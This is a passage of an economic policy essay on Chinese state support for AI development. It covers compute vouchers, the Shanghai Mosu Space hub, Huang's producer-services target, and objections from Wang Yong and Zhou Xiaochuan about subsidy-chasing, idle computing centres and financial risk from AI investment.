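Beijing and Shanghai help lower developers' costs. Beijing issues vouchers that reduce what developers pay for computing time. Shanghai opened a hub called Mosu Space in September 2023, with shared services for data, testing, computing and finance (Huanqiu). Start-ups there get free data, free office space and cheaper computing, according to Lingua Sinica.

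Huang includes vocational training and finance among the producer services he wants to expand, but he has no specific proposal for AI researchers or for funding AI companies. A national plan of April 2024 set out three years of courses, standards and certificates for digital engineers (China Electronics News). That should help factories use AI, but it is unlikely to produce the few people who can train a frontier model. The state has also set up a 60 billion yuan AI investment fund, but Huang Zhuo and Zhou find that state investors are reluctant to take risks and that small companies can't afford AI or are afraid to use it.

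Huang gives the state a large role. He endorses the five-year plan's list of priority industries and adds his own target, that producer services should rise from under 20 per cent of GDP to 30 per cent, but gives no date for reaching it. He values the increase at 12 trillion yuan, though it would be nearer 15 trillion using his more exact starting figure of 17 to 18 per cent.

His method relies more on competition than the target suggests. In his April 2024 speech, he argued that whoever controls the producer services in an industrial chain owns its core value, and that China should use opening-up, including its 22 free-trade zones, to force its own services to improve (Qi and colleagues). In the essay, he also says China should align its rules and standards with international ones.

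This plan is sensible for design or logistics but weak for large models. Washington restricts the chips China most wants to import, OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and Chinese registration rules make it hard for foreign models to reach the public there. A free-trade zone does not remove any of these barriers. Neither the essay nor the reported speech mentions AI safety, jobs that AI might replace or the regulation of models.

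### The main objections

In the same Peking University collection, the economist Wang Yong raises the problem of officials choosing winners. He supports state intervention in strategic industries such as advanced chips, where foreign suppliers can cut China off. In other industries he wants entrepreneurs to lead, because officials cannot judge uncertain technologies and companies come to depend on subsidies. He writes that some companies changed their registered address every year to collect new subsidies. He prefers tax cuts, or support for users and for products that meet a technical standard. By these criteria, Beijing's vouchers are better designed than a grant to a favoured developer, because they are useful only to developers that want computing time.

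Wang also worries that local governments will all rush into the same industries. Computing centres are an obvious candidate. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's new computing capacity was idle. Deloitte (2024) put the use of public clouds, which many customers share, at about 40 per cent, and that of private clouds at no more than 5 per cent. Its figures cover all kinds of computing, and the report appears to have been produced jointly with Alibaba, which sells public cloud services. Idle capacity can exist alongside a shortage of chips, because small centres with slow links between their chips can't handle large training runs, and building more of them doesn't help.

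Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, is more concerned with what happens if the investment fails. Qi Ning (亓宁, 2026) reports in *周小川：有必要储备好政策工具以应对AI投资风险* that, at a conference in Shanghai on 20 October 2026, Zhou doubted how far future AI would depend on data centres. Developers are shrinking models to fit in cars, laptops and phones, and using distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Zhou warned that with so much money going into AI, the failure of some of that investment could set off financial turmoil, and he said the government should prepare to support the economy and rescue some institutions. He also wanted prices, more than administrative orders, to guide the adjustment.

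Zhou was speaking about AI investment in general, not about Huang, and Huang is not known to have replied to this or the other objections. Whether Zhou is right depends mostly on how people use AI. A phone can handle a short question by itself, but an agent that works for hours on a company's accounts or software needs far more computation. If such agents spread, a general surplus of computing power is less likely than Zhou suggests, though a city that borrowed to build a centre with the wrong chips would still be at risk.
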